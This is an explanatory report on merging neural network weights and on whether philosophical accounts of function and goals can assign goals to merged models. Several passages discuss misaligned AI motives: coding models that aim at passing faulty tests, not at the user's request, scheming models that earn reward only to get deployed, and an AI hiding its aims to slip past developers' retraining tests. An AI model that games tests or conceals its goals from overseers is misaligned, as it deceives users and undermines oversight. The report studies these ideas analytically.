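# Attributing goals to merged neural networks with more than one training history

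## Merged models, goals and why training history is consulted

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers those calculations use. A large language model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to an input. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them step by step to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Unlike ordinary training, it starts from pretrained weights, as Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues explain in *Model soups* (2022). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

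Many people who fine-tune a model publish an adapter rather than a full new set of weights. An adapter is a small set of weight changes, trained while the base model stays fixed. Merging two adapters combines these changes and leaves the base model unchanged.

Merging is popular because it needs no training data and little computation, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than one of its parent models. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) estimates that roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for open language models are merges. Attributing goals to these models is a problem because a common way to find out what an AI system is aiming at is to look at how its developers trained it, and nobody trained the merged model itself.

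### Two formulas

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Write W₁ and W₂ for the weights of two parents, and a₁ and a₂ for their mixing weights, the numbers that set how much each parent contributes:

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 1

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the same formula for any number of parents. When the parents are fine-tuned versions of one base model, the average is called a "model soup", a name from Wortsman and colleagues.

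In a hypothetical network with only two weights, the base model is (2, 1). One developer fine-tunes it and gets parent A, (4, 2); another gets parent B, (1, 5). With mixing weights of ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B, the merge is (3, 3), because its first weight is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3 and its second is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3.

The other basic formula works with changes instead of totals. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. Writing W₀ for the base, T₁ and T₂ for the task vectors and s for a scaling number, which does the work of a mixing weight here:

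W = W₀ + s(T₁ + T₂)

In the toy network, A's task vector is (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1) and B's is (1, 5) − (2, 1) = (−1, 4). Their sum is (1, 5), so with s = 1 the merge is (2, 1) + (1, 5) = (3, 6). No weighted average of A and B gives that network, since every such average lies on the straight line between them. With s = ½, both formulas give the equal average, (2.5, 3.5).

In this example, A's training raised the first weight by 2 and B's training lowered it by 1. Adding the task vectors therefore raises it by 1, to a value that neither developer's training favoured.

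Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. Addition also works well, at least for image classifiers, where networks built by adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of their two specialised parent models.

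### Why the parents normally share a base model

Both formulas match weights by position, which makes sense only if weights in the same position serve the same function. They usually do not in networks that started from different random weights.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can fail because the units inside a layer have no fixed order. For example, suppose a network has two internal units whose results are added together. The first unit multiplies the input x by 2 on the way in and by 3 on the way out, and the second has zeros for both, so the output is 6x. Swapping the two units leaves the output at 6x. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes every incoming weight 1 and every outgoing weight 1.5, so the output becomes 1.5x + 1.5x = 3x, half of what each version produces. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing makes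 separate training runs settle on the same one.

To test whether two networks can be averaged, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. Crisostomi defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, a path of low loss joins the networks.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on image classifiers. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The difference seems to come from a shared stretch of early training, during which units take on their roles. Fine-tuning then mostly leaves those roles in place.

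Distance is also part of the explanation. On clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of about 178 between two fine-tuned networks and about 822 between two trained from scratch. Under Song and Zheng's bound, the loss of an equal average of two networks exceeds their mean loss by at most K/8 times the squared distance between them, where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. At 4.6 times the distance, the allowed excess is about 21 times larger. Because this is only an upper bound, it shows that networks close together are safe to average, but not that distant ones must fail.

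A common ancestor helps with merging only while its descendants stay near it, so some closely related models still fail to merge. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found a low-loss path from the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to its ordinary instruction-following version, but not to its Coder and Math versions, which had gone through long further pretraining.

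There are also exceptions among models that don't share a base. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found low-loss paths between some separately pretrained large models, though results differed between model families. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, averaged Qwen models of different sizes after padding the smaller one or trimming the larger one to fit. Their best merge of a 14-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.7525 on average across a set of benchmarks, against 0.7044 and 0.7424 for the parents. But one parent's mixing weight was never more than 4% in that experiment, and near-equal mixes often collapsed. The parents of a merged model therefore normally share a base, with a long common training history and a short separate one.

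### Behaviour, function and goal

This section distinguishes behaviour, function and goal, which people confuse in everyday speech. A behaviour is what a system does, described without reference to its purpose. A function is what a part or trait is for, so the part or trait can succeed or fail at it. A goal is an outcome that a whole system's actions are directed at and can be judged by.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* retells an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske that separates behaviour from function. A whirlwind happens to assemble an exact copy of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves just as the original's does, but Dretske held that the copy's gauge does not have the function of indicating fuel. On this view, if both needles stick at "full", the original gauge has malfunctioned, while the copy's needle has merely stopped moving. Theories of function disagree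 about such cases. Neither gauge has a goal, though a driver looking for a petrol station does.

Goals are harder to infer from behaviour than functions are, because different goals can lead to the same actions. If developers train a coding model by rewarding programs that pass a set of automatic tests, its goal might be to write programs that do what the user asked for, or to write programs that pass the tests. As long as the tests are correct, the same program achieves both goals, so observing the model's behaviour can't distinguish them. The two goals lead to different programs when a test is faulty, for example when the user wants a list in ascending order and the test checks for descending order.

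An observer may never see such a case, or may see it only after the model is in use and has done harm, so people consult the training record. If training included faulty tests and rewarded the programs that passed them, it strengthened whatever inside the network led to passing tests, which is evidence for the second goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on AI risk, generalises this reasoning to the claim that training should favour internal patterns whose behaviour causes training to strengthen them.

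The same essay describes three kinds of motivation that could fit a reward signal equally well. A model might seek reward for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and earn reward only so that its developers will deploy it, which the essay calls scheming. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high reward. Models with these different motivations could behave the same way in training and very differently afterwards, so choosing between the three explanations requires other considerations, such as which motivations pretraining made likely. The training record is thus fairly weak evidence about a model's goals, even when the model has only one training history.

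### A network with several pasts

So far, we have used training history evidentially, as a clue to what is now inside the network. Some philosophers go further and treat history as constitutive. They hold that the past is part of what makes something a function, a thought or a goal, so a system with the wrong past would lack it whatever its internal structure. The best-known thought experiment about this comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987).

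Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him as he stood nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks away, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Although no one can tell the replica from the original, Davidson held that it recognises nobody and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them from anything.

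Davidson added in a footnote that he was not ruling out thought in artificial or accidental beings; Swampman just needs time to acquire a suitable history. Among the many replies to the story, *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking* disputes that it makes sense at all.

A merged network differs from Swampman, who has no relevant past and resembles Davidson only by accident. The merge (3, 3) in the toy example is not an accident, because its weights come from A's and B's weights, which came from training. But the merge had no training run of its own, so no training step ever adjusted its two weights in response to how it behaved. Its history consists of the base model's pretraining, A's fine-tuning and B's fine-tuning, each of which shaped some other network.

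Merging causes trouble both for using training history as evidence of a model's goal and for treating it as part of what makes the goal what it is. Suppose model A's developers rewarded passing tests, model B's developers rewarded code that human reviewers found clear, and the merged model writes clear code that passes its tests. Both training records may be good evidence, but neither covers how the two sets of changes act together, or which has more influence when clarity and test results conflict. The problem is deeper for someone who thinks history partly constitutes the goal, because they have to say whose history counts, and by what rule, before there is any fact about the merged model's goal to find.

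### Two meanings of "emergent"

Papers on merging use the word "emergent" to mean two different things, which can mislead anyone asking these questions.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, describe behaviour that arises from fine-tuning although it was never an explicit training target. This report calls it *untrained behaviour*. In one of their cases, language models fine-tuned only on bad medical advice also began to give harmful answers to general questions unrelated to medicine. The behaviour is present in the parent model before any merging takes place.

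Other papers call something emergent when the merged model does it and no parent does. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a question about two figures in a financial table. The finance parent misread one figure, and the mathematics parent brought in unrelated entities. The merged model read both figures correctly and did the calculation. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) measures emergence as the share of questions the final model gets right out of those that every starting model got wrong. It was 13.95% on ARC-C, a science test, and 2.26% on the harder MATH benchmark. ARC-C is multiple choice, so lucky guesses could account for some of the 13.95%. The term for this kind of case is *new behaviour*.

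An untrained behaviour comes from a particular training run, even though nobody was aiming at it, so an investigator can find that run in the training records and study it. A new behaviour has no such run behind it. Whether a behaviour is labelled new also depends on how well someone has tested the parent models, since a parent might have shown the same behaviour if asked in a slightly different way.

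## Choosing a historical account of goals

A merged model's histories bear on its goals only if some rule connects histories to goals. Philosophers have developed such rules mainly for biology, to explain why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. In these theories, called historical accounts, functions or goals depend on past selection or learning. Defenders of these accounts disagree about what kind of history is enough, and the answer affects whether a network that nobody trained can have functions or goals.

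### From Wright's rule to selected effects

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that sound doesn't explain why hearts exist, so it is a side effect.

This rule counts some effects as functions when they are not. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. Gas leaks from a hose and poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

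The selected effects theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, requires a history of selection. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, reduce the published versions to four conditions:

- Some ancestors had the trait and others had an alternative to it.
- Having the trait made ancestors more likely to produce a certain effect.
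- Producing that effect gave some of them more offspring than they would have had with the alternative.
- This advantage influenced how common the trait is today.

When all four hold, the effect is the trait's function. The gas leak fails because it has no ancestors and never competed with anything.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons for accepting a selected effects theory. It distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses. It explains why traits exist. It also makes sense of malfunction, because a heart gets its function from what earlier hearts did and so keeps that function even when it can no longer pump. The third reason is important for merged networks. If a parent network refuses dangerous requests and the merged network doesn't, calling this a failure rather than just a change requires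 a standard that still applies when nothing in the merged network meets it.

Selection can also favour a part that harms the whole. Some fruit flies carry a gene that sabotages sperm carrying the rival version of it. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, notes that a male with one copy has the gene in 95–99% of his working sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. Biologists don't call sabotage the gene's function, so the full theory adds that a trait must have helped the larger system containing it. This requirement is hard to apply to merges. A circuit (a group of weights that work together on some task) may have helped parent A during training, but the merge is a different system, which the circuit has not yet helped or harmed.

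### Dropping selection, copying or both

Buller points out that philosophers had been defending two theories under one name. The weak theory requires only that a trait is hereditary and that it helped its bearers' ancestors survive or reproduce by producing a certain effect. The strong theory also requires that selection favoured the trait over alternatives in a shared environment. The environment must be shared because, in Buller's comparison, someone who lifts a chair has not shown more strength than someone who fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor.

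The weak theory, which Buller prefers, doesn't require a trait to have had rivals. Suppose a trait helps make sperm and egg cells, and by chance no mutation ever produced a rival to it. The trait has a function on the weak theory but not on the strong one, which requires that selection favoured the trait over a rival.

Similarly, both parents of a merged network might inherit a grammar circuit from the base model, even if no replacement was tested during either fine-tuning run. On the weak theory, what the circuit contributed to each parent can be enough to give it a function. The strong theory also requires competition with alternatives, which one would have to look for in pretraining.

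Garson keeps the competition but drops copying, a central requirement of Millikan's version. On Garson's generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce, or simply to persist, better than alternatives in a population. Garson's main example is connections between neurons, some of which outlast others because of what they do, although connections have no offspring. Garson argues that this kind of history, like natural selection, separates functions from accidents, explains why a connection exists and allows for malfunction, so anyone who accepts selected effects for those reasons should accept it too. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* lists trial-and-error learning and the immune system's selection of antibodies as further selection processes that run within one lifetime.

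An obvious objection to dropping the copying requirement is that too many things persist. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but a rock's hardness isn't for resisting erosion. In a later defence of the theory, Garson replies that such rocks are not a population, because members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics responded with the case of rocks in a tumbler, which do affect one another's chances because they grind each other down. Garson concedes that a similar case, in which rocks smash together as they roll down a mountain, calls for a substantive revision. But theories that require copying face the same problem. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split in two isn't malfunctioning. The rocks therefore give little reason to restore the copying requirement.

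Garson also accepts that one trait can have conflicting functions. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine instead during one person's lifetime. Although some critics see this as a defect, it looks like an advantage for merged networks, because two parents' training may well have shaped the same circuit for incompatible functions.

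Nicholas Shea avoids the problem of rocks by giving a list instead of a general definition. Butlin reports that, for Shea, both natural selection and learning from feedback can give a feature a function. (Shea also counts contributions to an organism's persistence.) Learning is included because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that produce outcomes robustly, that is, in varied circumstances. A list is less satisfying than a definition, but using one doesn't require showing that learning is a form of selection.

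### From functions to goals

A heart has a function without aiming at anything, so a theory of functions is not yet a theory of goals. Butlin tries to supply the missing step, and does so for machine learning in particular. The starting point is Dretske, the philosopher behind the fuel-gauge example, who held that an output is an action under three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
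2. The system learns to produce that output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking brings food, and learning connects the state to the pecking.

Butlin objects that AlexNet meets them too. AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights, until an internal pattern that correlates with pandas produces the label "panda". AlexNet has learned something and has the function of classifying images, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

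What it lacks, for Butlin, is a history of learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning has this sensitivity. The system receives a reward after each output, not a correct answer, and its outputs affect which inputs come next. Butlin's main example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, training adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

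R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

In a simple game, a door has 1 point behind it, and a corridor gives no points but leads to a room with 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. On the first trip, the error for entering the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so that estimate doesn't change, but the estimate for collecting the points in the room rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for entering the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25 as credit passes back from the room. The estimate for the door never exceeds 1, so the system now prefers the corridor.

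Butlin defines an agent as a system that has come to match some of its outputs to its inputs through a process that involves learning. That process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes. All agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense. A program that plans a route on a ready-made map is not an agent, because it learns nothing. Nor is a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A system that stops learning after training is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

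Someone could record what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation and train a second network, by supervised learning, to do the same. Butlin holds that the second network has no goals. Its training only matched outputs to examples, so instrumental value explains its behaviour only by way of the training data.

One might object that two systems that would act alike in every circumstance can't differ in their goals. Butlin answers that accounts based on what happens at the moment of action don't easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a fairly weak reason to bring in history, because DQN's outputs change its later inputs and AlexNet's don't, so one can tell them apart without looking at their pasts. Only the mimic case requires history, and people's intuitions about it differ.

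Butlin then puts functions and goals into one framework. A process of selection or learning that creates standards of success has five elements: an entity with features that can stay or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features stay. In training, the entity is the network and the features are combinations of weights. Features acquire functions when feedback stabilises them. Goals arise only when the process also uses stored information about which events follow which to gain more reward over an episode.

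Merging networks by formula involves no environment, outputs or feedback, so it can't create a function or a goal on Butlin's account. If the merged network has a function or goal, it comes from the parent networks or from something that happens after merging, such as selection among finished merges.

### Language models trained by prediction and by reward

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During that training, the model's guess has no effect on the text it sees next. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would be useful, but its training could not have taught it to plan for that purpose. Butlin says such a model would need training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs.

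Developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning, which can meet both of Butlin's conditions. How clearly it does so depends on what counts as one output. If a model writes a reply, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated question, one can treat the whole reply as a single output. The model then resembles the slot machine player, and the conditions fail. If each word is an output, early words change the input for later ones and the score covers the sequence, so the conditions seem to hold. Agents that write software are a clearer case because they run a program, read the error message and edit the code. Their outputs change their inputs whether an output is a word or a whole reply.

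Many current language models therefore probably have goals in Butlin's sense. They may have them to different degrees, because Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning comes to explain more of what they do. If one parent of a merged model learned to write code by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating the first parent's code, the two could behave almost identically, but only the first would contribute a goal to the merge.

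Other philosophers use a language model's selection history for a different purpose, to explain how its outputs can be right or wrong about the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats training history as a way to settle what counts as success. Training stabilises dispositions to predict text, much as natural selection stabilises dispositions to find food. But a model can succeed at predicting text while describing the world incorrectly, as when it predicts "Sydney" in a document that wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital.

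Reinforcement learning from human feedback may close this gap. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. The argument is that when people prefer truthful answers, the model acquires the function of getting facts right, so a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard. A stronger version of the argument holds that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model may have to keep track of the board to predict legal moves.

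The argument from human feedback has a weak point. The second network stands in for the reviewers, who can reward only what seems true to them. Training may have strengthened a circuit because it produced true answers or because it produced convincing ones. Where the two always went together, the training record does not determine which effect is the circuit's function. The same uncertainty arose for the coding model whose tests were usually correct.

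### Whether gradient descent selects anything

These applications assume that training resembles natural selection closely enough for the account to apply. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, while ordinary training adjusts a single network. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Whole networks don't compete or reproduce, and the changes to the weights aren't random.

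One reply is that the network itself contains a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random starting weights to the variation in a population, with gradient descent strengthening the useful patterns and weakening the rest, though in a strongly directed way. Such a population easily meets Garson's requirement that members affect one another's prospects. Suppose a toy network with weights u and v outputs u² + v² and is trained to output 1. If u starts at 0.4 and v at 0.1, they contribute 0.16 and 0.01, a ratio of 16 to 1. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same percentage, so the ratio stays the same, and the contributions are 16/17 and 1/17 when the output reaches 1 and training stops. Without u, the contribution of v would have grown to 1. The presence of u therefore limits v, which is a kind of competition, although both weights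 still contribute to the output.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation can happen without a population. It requires random variation, states that persist for different lengths of time, and enough memory that each state lasts about as long as the recent ones did. Arthur's example is a single combination lock, which does not reproduce. It has 23 letter wheels and a 23-letter target phrase. Trying random combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters have to be found in a fixed order.

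Arthur counts neural networks among the systems that work this way. Two of the conditions fit well. Weights usually change quickly while the loss is high and slowly once it is low, so good states last, and small steps provide the memory. Randomness fits less well, because gradient descent calculates its steps, but this may not matter much for functions. Random mutation is important to biology because it shows that evolution needs no foresight, but a feature can exist because of its earlier effects whether or not the changes that led to it were random.

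A bigger problem is that Arthur's conditions explain adaptation, not function. A single boulder that sheds its soft layers until it reaches a hard one seems to meet them, so the counterexample about rocks applies again once we drop the requirement of a population.

Shea's list gives the simplest answer. Training a network is learning from feedback, and on Shea's account that confers functions whether or not it is also selection. But none of these replies implies that merging itself confers functions. Averaging changes the weights in one large step, with no feedback before or after it. On Arthur's conditions, it doesn't even preserve memory unless the merged network happens to perform about as well as its parents.

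### How much a function explains

Even if training confers functions, citing a function may explain less than it seems to. Selected effects theorists claim that a trait's function helps to explain why the trait exists, but Christie and colleagues argue that it does so only under restrictive assumptions. Suppose that zebras evolved stripes because stripes deter biting flies. If the flies' preferences stay fixed, "to deter flies" fairly summarizes what happened. But suppose the flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common. Then stripes helped only because they were rare, and would attract flies if most animals had them. The four conditions still give stripes the function of deterring flies, but citing that function omits the rarity that made stripes helpful.

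Among the Gouldian finches of northern Australia, aggressive red-headed birds take nest holes from black-headed ones but suffer heavily when they fight each other. Wild populations have about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one. In the simplest model, a nest is worth V and a fight between two aggressive birds does harm C, so each of them gets (V − C)/2 on average. Two peaceful birds get V/2 each, and when the types meet, the aggressive bird gets V and the peaceful one gets nothing. The types do equally well when aggressive birds make up V/C of the population, so a share of one quarter would mean that a fight does four times as much harm as the nest is worth. The function of the aggression is to win nests, but that function can't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive.

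In training, too, whether a circuit lowers the loss depends on the other circuits present at the time, which also change. A circuit in parent A may have helped only because it corrected another circuit's mistakes. Correcting those mistakes would then be its function, but we could not infer from this what it does in a merge where the other circuit is much weaker.

Garson adds that selection may explain why zebras in general have stripes, but one particular zebra seems to have them because of its own development. A question about a merged model's goals is about one particular network, so it is safer to use functions as standards for judging what a circuit does than as full explanations of why the merged model behaves as it does.

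### History as part of a goal and history as evidence

Theories of function from Wright to Shea, and Butlin's theory of goals, treat history as constitutive, meaning that a system's past is part of what makes something its function or goal. If this is right about goals, two networks with exactly the same weights and surroundings can have different goals because their pasts differ. If history is only evidence of goals, the two networks have the same goals, and someone who fully understood the weights would not need the training record to identify them.

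*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses history as evidence. It treats motivations as a way of predicting what an AI will do, without claiming that the network contains a separate part for each motive. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. One measure of a pattern's influence compares the model with and without it:

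influence = KL(outputs without the pattern ‖ outputs with the pattern)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks, but on only a tenth once researchers disable some pattern. Measured by KL divergence, the pattern's influence on whether the model cheats is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. If disabling the pattern didn't change how often the model cheats, the influence would be 0.

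One can predict which patterns gain influence by drawing a diagram of causes and effects in training. A coding agent's actions affect how many tests pass and how highly another model rates the code. The reward is the sum of these two numbers, and a higher reward strengthens the patterns behind the actions. A motive gains influence if acting on it starts a chain of effects in the diagram that strengthens the motive. For example, an AI might want a large reward number to appear in a log file. If it gets that number by passing tests, training strengthens the motive, because passing tests also raises the reward used in training. Editing the log file directly doesn't change that reward, so it doesn't strengthen the motive.

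Predicting a model's motive depends on both how training selects among motives and how likely each one was to begin with. That initial likelihood depends on pretraining, on how simple the motive is and on how much reasoning it takes to act on. The essay loosely compares this to updating probabilities on evidence. If an intended motive starts at 90% and a test-passing motive at 10%, and training favours test-passing by a factor of three, the odds become 0.9 to 0.3, so the intended motive is still more likely, at 75%. Developers' tests add another round of selection. For example, developers might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful and retrain it if it accepts. This selects against models that openly seek reward, but it may not remove an AI that hides its aims in order to reach users.

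The model can fail in several ways. If developers penalise a form of cheating early on, the AI may never try it again, even where a subtler version would have been rewarded. A single diagram doesn't capture this effect of the order of events. An AI might also reflect on its motives, or pick up new ones from other AIs while in use, and these changes could eventually matter more than training.

For a merged network, the historical account also has a gap, because neither parent's training record covers the combination. Each pattern gained influence alongside the other patterns in its own parent, so the two records are more useful for listing motives to look for than for predicting which motive will determine behavior when motives conflict.

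### What copies and mixtures inherit

Developers normally train one set of weights and then copy it to many machines. If copies didn't inherit functions and goals, hardly any model in use would have them, so a workable account has to let copies inherit both.

Millikan's version extends to copies most easily, because it is about copying. Garson's is less clear when a circuit got its function by persisting, since the circuit in the copied file is new and hasn't outlasted anything. Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, and a copy has not been through reinforcement learning. But that learning directly explains the copy's weights, and it doesn't directly explain a mimic's, so it seems fair to extend Butlin's account to copies.

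Historical accounts are harder to apply when a merge mixes its parents' weights. When parents (4, 2) and (1, 5) produced the merge (3, 3), neither weight matched the corresponding weight of either parent. Averaging weights therefore differs from genetic inheritance, in which a child receives whole genes from each parent. If anything passes to the merge intact, it is a larger pattern, such as a circuit that still detects faulty tests after its weights have shifted. Whether such a circuit has survived has to be measured, and whether it then keeps its old function depends on the historical account used.

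Shea's account is the most practical choice for attributing functions to a merged network's parts, because it covers ordinary training without raising a dispute about populations. Butlin's account is the better choice for attributing goals, for readers who think that a network's history is part of what it is for it to have a goal. Readers who mainly want to predict behaviour need neither account and can use the training records as evidence. The purposes intended by a merged network's makers are a separate possible source of goals. The table's verdicts on mixtures extend each account beyond the cases it was designed for.

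| Account | What bears the function or goal | What confers it | Does an exact copy inherit it? | Does a mixture inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Anything that is there because of its effects | Any process in which effects explain existence | Yes, if the original's effects explain why the copy exists | Yes, for patterns that are there because of what they did in a parent |
| Selected effects (Millikan, Neander) | A trait with ancestors | Selection over alternatives | Yes | Only for patterns similar enough to count as reproductions |
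| Buller's weak theory | A hereditary trait | A contribution to ancestors' survival or reproduction | Yes | As for selected effects, but including patterns that never had rivals |
| Garson's generalised theory | A trait in a population | Reproducing or persisting better than alternatives | Probably; less clear if the original only persisted | Unclear, since the pattern persisted in a parent and not in the merge |
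| Shea | A stabilised feature | Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's persistence | Probably | Probably, for patterns that feedback stabilised in a parent and that survive merging |
| Butlin | A whole system, for goals | Learning that is sensitive to instrumental value | Probably | Open, especially if only one parent had such learning or the parents had different rewards |
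| *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* | A cognitive pattern, as a tool for prediction | Nothing; training is evidence of which patterns have influence | Yes, the evidence applies in full | In part; the evidence doesn't cover how the parents' patterns interact |

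## Writing down the histories behind one set of weights

Every historical account depends on facts about how the parents were trained. Nobody can recover those facts from the merged weights alone, so someone has to record them while people still know them. In the toy network, the merge (3, 3) came from parents (4, 2) and (1, 5), with mixing weights of ⅔ and ⅓. But the equal average of (2, 2) and (4, 4) is also (3, 3), and a single ordinary training run could have ended there too.

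A record that is good enough for attributing goals has six entries:

- the base model and how its developers made it
- each parent's training data, its objective (the loss or reward that its training used) and the length of its training
- the merge rule
- the mixing weights
- how the developers chose the mixing weights, including the candidates they rejected
- any training after the merge

The objective needs recording as well as the data, because Butlin's account treats learning by reward and learning by imitation differently.

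How long parents are trained affects how well they merge. Developers commonly train each parent until its loss on held-out data is lowest. Earlier research on image models and on T5, a text model, found that training well past this point made merges worse. But *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) recommends training past that point for the kind of language model behind most chatbots, when the merge rule discards many of the weight changes before combining the rest.

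The merge rule needs its own entry because the same parents and mixing weights can produce different networks. A popular alternative to averaging is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between W₁ and W₂, and t runs from 0 to 1, the formula is:

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

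Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), SLERP gives about (0.71, 0.71), while the plain average is (0.5, 0.5). The two methods give nearly the same result when the angle between the parents is small.

Mixing weights matter at least as much. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn in several stages, found that a merged model's performance varies very unevenly with the mixing weights, because each capability responds differently to the size of its task vector. The record should also show whether one parent descends from another. If B was trained from A's finished weights, B's task vector already contains all of A's change, so adding the two task vectors counts A's training twice.

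### Merging in recent models

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a fairly simple case, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Its developers trained two experts, called Marathon and Sprint, from a shared line of checkpoints and took their equal average. The saved files could store equivalent parts of the two networks in different layouts, so the developers converted them to a common layout before averaging. The merge beat both parents on two benchmarks (AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1), fell between them on a third and did slightly worse than the stronger parent on a fourth. The developers accordingly describe merging as a way to balance capabilities, not as a uniform improvement. They also tried another merging method and chose the equal average partly because of its benchmark results.

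*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a more complicated history, for a language model that handles corporate requests on a company's own servers. The developers started three reinforcement learning runs from one fine-tuned checkpoint, each for a different domain. Long training on a single domain had damaged general performance, so none of the three resulting experts could serve as the final model. The developers merged two of them by SLERP, using different coefficients for different groups of weights within each layer, and then merged the result with the general expert at a coefficient of 0.8. They chose all the coefficients by grid search, trying many combinations of values and comparing the results. They also tried a short round of training after the merge, but dropped it because it required extra computation and didn't improve quality.

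A coefficient such as 0.8 is ambiguous unless the record states which network corresponds to 0 and which to 1. Suppose the first stage had simply averaged its two experts. A coefficient of 0.8 could then mean that the three experts' shares are 10%, 10% and 80%, with the general expert contributing the most, or 40%, 40% and 20%, with the general expert contributing the least.

Merging can also happen before any fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that the chip maker NVIDIA pretrained on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run performs worse than it would after that final phase. NVIDIA's developers averaged recent checkpoints to estimate this improvement with little compute. They then chose one such average, taken over a stretch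 of 500 billion tokens, as the base for alignment training. Someone who fine-tunes this base model and records only its name would leave a merge out of the history.

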